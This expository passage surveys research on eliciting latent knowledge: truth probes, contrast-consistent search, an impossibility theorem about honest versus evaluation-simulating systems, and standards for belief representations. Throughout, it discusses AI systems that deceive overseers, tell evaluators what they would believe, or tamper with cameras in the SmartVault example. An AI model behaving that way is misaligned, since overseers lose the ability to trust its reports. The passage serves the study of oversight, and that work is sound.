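Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without finding the right ones. They recorded the scores of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on a new question departed from the usual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a similar aim for the vault, distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. Such a detector tests whether the model reached its answer by the usual method. Because usual and unusual methods can each give true or false answers, an alarm shows only that the answer should be checked.

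### Eliciting answers without trusted labels

If labels are the problem, researchers can try to do without them. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose scores for the two, p₊ and p₋, behave like the probabilities of opposite claims. Training minimizes

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

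The first term is small when the scores add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by scoring every statement 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that the second term prevents the scores from measuring how strongly a model believes something. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme scores however confident the model is.

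Mallen and colleagues found that CCS recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. It recovered only 15% when they trained it on all the questions without separating Alice's from Bob's, as one would have to in practice.

Researchers in programs run by Anthropic and the training organization MATS tested such methods under more realistic conditions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, compared methods that use no labels with methods trained on easy labeled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. They studied three difficulties:

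- **Conspicuous features other than truth.** On a dataset of political statements, most methods detected a statement's political leaning better than its truth, although the prompt asked about truth.
- **Unbalanced data.** The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Methods without labels did poorly even when half the training examples were malicious, partly because they picked up features such as length, and often did worse when malicious examples were rare or absent.
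- **Questions without a factual answer.** The researchers mixed school mathematics with political opinions, on which a good method should be uncertain. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions, and one ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct.

They also tried combining several probes, and combining unlabeled data with easy labeled questions. Each sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three difficulties. They warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no right answers to check against.

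Training without correctness labels means lucky answers are no longer labeled as correct, but the hidden states still contain the cues that led to those answers. A method that looks for any consistent way to divide statements can divide them by political leaning as easily as by truth.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains the model itself to answer in a separate, honest persona. It reports that this persona detected with 96% accuracy whether a model was using tricks that its developers had secretly trained into it. The paper argues that the persona must be using latent knowledge, because an outside observer couldn't see the tricks. It acknowledges that the persona relies partly on shortcuts, because another model wrote the training examples.

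### Truthful answers and honest ones

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish two properties that correctness labels conflate. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable given what it has observed.

The difference matters whenever a system is mistaken or lies. Here are four ways it could come to say that the diamond is in the vault:

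| Where the diamond is | The system's best guess | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | In the vault | No | Yes |
| Stolen | Stolen | No | No |
| In the vault | Stolen | Yes | No |

In the last row, the system tries to deceive its overseer but accidentally tells the truth. A correctness label would group this failed lie with the honest, true answer in the first row.

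A model can be honest in this sense without knowing the answer, because the definition requires only its best guess. If a model is asked where someone was born and gives Sweden a 40% chance and no other country more than 20%, "Sweden" is its honest answer, even though it is guessing. Friedl and colleagues note that one could instead interpret the question as asking how probable each answer is, which would require a different definition.

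They next ask when honest and truthful answers coincide. One of their examples is a soccer referee who relies on assistants to judge whether a player is offside. If the assistants are right 99% of the time, a good referee will still honestly make a few wrong calls because the information is insufficient. If the assistants are always right but the referee wrongly believes they have taken bribes, the referee may honestly reject a true report.

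In the paper, an answer is knowable if the available observations give it a probability of 1. It is guessable if the observations single it out as the most likely answer, with a probability of error of 0. The two definitions are equivalent, so "guessable" here excludes ordinary lucky guesses. For example, a person's name makes their country guessable if only Swedes have that name, but not if it points to Sweden 90% of the time. The country is guessable in the first case even if the model would give the same answer about a person with that name born in Minnesota. Knowability in this sense is therefore closer to safety than to sensitivity.

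If the answer is knowable and the system is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that a system's probabilities approach the true ones as its decisions approach the best possible under every change to its environment. The true probability of a knowable answer is 1, so once the system's error is below 0.5, it assigns the right answer a probability above 0.5, and its best guess must be right.

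This result assumes that the system's answer does not influence the facts it is about, and that the best decision depends on how the environment works. It also assumes that the system observes its inputs correctly and divides the world into the same variables as its overseers do. This last condition sets aside the possibility that an advanced system might have no single concept that corresponds to "diamond", which Christiano and colleagues consider a central difficulty.

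### The impossibility theorem

The agreement between honest and truthful answers suggests the simple training method of rewarding true answers. But developers can reward only what an evaluator judges to be true. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that says what the evaluator would believe. The term generalizes "human simulator", since the evaluator could also be a program or another AI system.

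Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer consistently overlooks one kind of bug, the model earns the most reward by calling code with that bug correct, so every fully capable system trained this way becomes an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful because the model cannot learn to predict them. Similarly, lucky guesses in a probe's training data mislead the probe only if it can predict which guesses will succeed.

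The impossibility theorem covers the case where the engineer makes no mistakes in training. It has four premises:

1. The training reward depends on the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
4. The training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

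Training may produce an evaluation simulator, which aims to predict the engineer's verdict, instead of an honest system, which aims to say whether code works. The same answers are best for both aims throughout training, so the reward can't favor either. The two systems give different answers when someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem establishes only that training "may" go wrong, so it doesn't predict how often training would produce an evaluation simulator. Its fourth premise, indifference, is the easiest to challenge. The paper's abstract presents the result as covering any training strategy that depends only on a system's behavior, but the formal theorem also needs this premise. If training reliably favored honest systems for some other reason, such as their simplicity, the premise would be false and the theorem would not apply.

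Christiano and colleagues looked for a reason that training would favor an honest reporter over a human simulator. Honest reporting might be simpler, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to translate it. But people's model of the world may be simple and the predictor's very detailed. Translating every relevant detail could be more complex than imitating a person's reasoning, in which case a preference for simple reporters would favor the human simulator.

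### Does the ambiguity return through a probe's labels?

The theorem is about rewarding a system for its answers, so it doesn't directly rule out probes, which use information from inside the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback based on a system's internal workings.

But training a probe also rewards outputs according to an evaluator's labels. Suppose that a model's hidden states contain one direction that represents whether a statement is true and another that represents whether people would believe it. If the two agree on every statement that people can label, a probe can reach the same training score with either. The probe has access to the truth, but the labels don't determine which direction it uses, so the ambiguity in the theorem applies to the probe too.

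The risk is plausible for language models because predicting what people will write often requires representing what they believe. Christiano and colleagues mention that researchers looking for a neuron for the diamond itself could instead find one for "human thinks there is a diamond".

Probes still have some advantages. A linear probe can't simulate a person's reasoning on its own, so it can become an evaluation simulator only if the model has already computed something close to the evaluator's verdict. Researchers can also compare different directions and check how each relates to the rest of the model. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, the training labels fit both the truth and the model's output, and the probes mostly learned the truth. That is encouraging, though a representation of what people believe could be harder to separate from the truth than Bob's artificial errors.

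Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that imitates people should report tampering only when people would, so even one report is informative. This stops working if researchers train the reporters to disagree just to make them more varied.

Another proposal uses the model's ability to imitate evaluators. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could bring even an evaluation simulator's answers closer to the truth. But the developers have no ideal evaluator to train with, so they have to hope that the model correctly predicts what one would accept on questions they can't check.

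### Objections to belief probes

Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a similar objection to probes for the truth of given statements. They trained probes on the hidden states of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model as it read simple true and false claims about subjects such as cities and animals. The probes did well on new subjects but failed on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In one set of tests, five of six probes trained without negations did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly when the training data included some negated sentences. CCS did little better than guessing, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%, although its scores for statements and their negations were consistent.

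A probe learns to predict its labels, and on the simple facts people can agree about, many properties besides truth match those labels. For example, a true statement is usually also commonly believed and easy to verify online. If some labels are wrong because of a common misconception, a probe for what people believe will score better than a probe for truth.

The probes may have failed on negations partly because of the choice of layer. Levinstein and Herrmann used relatively late layers, while Mallen and colleagues later found that probes generalize better from middle layers. But a better layer wouldn't resolve the general objection, because changing the layer doesn't help when the labels can't distinguish truth from common belief.

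### What a belief probe should have to show

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly match the truth on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should treat rewordings alike, give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and extend sensibly to combinations of statements.
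- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the hidden states should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation when it produces its answers.

Each standard is a matter of degree. A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If the researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation.

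Herrmann and Levinstein explain why to require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, by comparing the search for a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can identify the speaker's mistakes later. Researchers would likewise first find a representation that works for true beliefs and then use it to look for false ones.

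In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply the four standards to language models and defend the view that models can have beliefs. In large models, probes matched the truth well, and changing hidden states along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions consistent across subjects, which weakens the earlier evidence against uniformity.

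Dies and colleagues interpret their own probes more cautiously, treating the probabilities as estimates of how strongly a model's representations support a statement, without assuming that the model has a single hidden set of beliefs to measure. On this view, moderate coherence is a finding about the model and no reason to abandon the measurements.

A representation of what people commonly believe could still meet all four standards. It would be accurate on settled facts, largely coherent and similar across subjects, and a model that predicts human text would probably use it. To distinguish such a representation from a belief, researchers need tasks in which the truth and common opinion lead to different behavior. In the vault, for example, changing a representation of where the diamond is should change the predictor's forecast of what an independent sensor will detect. Changing a representation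 of what the guards think should change only the forecast of what the guards will do.

Even a probe that met the standards perfectly would not distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. If an obscure painter's name leads a model to firmly believe that she came from Sweden, a good belief probe should detect that belief whether or not it is true. Learning how the model formed the belief would require another test, such as a fact swap.

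### When an overseer needs knowledge

For many purposes, an answer only needs to be reliably true. A company that uses a probe to send easy questions to a cheap model doesn't need to know whether the model recalls the answers or guesses them from names, as long as new questions resemble the old ones and someone regularly checks a sample. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that people can sometimes trust a system without examining its internal states, for example if it gives dependable estimates of its own uncertainty.

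A reporter that is reliable on average can still fail when a system searches for answers or plans that will win approval. Suppose the SmartVault considers a million plans for stopping a skilled thief. Only 50 would protect the diamond, and another 100 would lose it without the reporter detecting the loss. The reporter correctly rejects the rest, so its accuracy is 99.99%. But the system will choose among the 150 plans that the reporter approves, and two-thirds of those lose the diamond. The overseer needs a sensitive reporter, one whose answer would change if the diamond were gone, even if the cause were a trick that people can't recognize. A high score on ordinary plans is little evidence of that sensitivity.

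Sometimes an overseer needs to know what a model believes, whether or not the belief is true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It could recommend a good candidate and give a plausible reason while relying on the applicant's race or gender. The recommendation might turn out well, so checking results wouldn't reveal the problem, but evidence about the model's internal reasons might.

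Mallen and colleagues point out that a method for eliciting knowledge can help even if it is no better than existing sources, provided it makes different mistakes. If a human reviewer and a probe each miss 10% of thefts independently, together they miss only 1%. If the probe has instead learned to predict the reviewer's opinion, it misses the same thefts, and together they still miss 10%.
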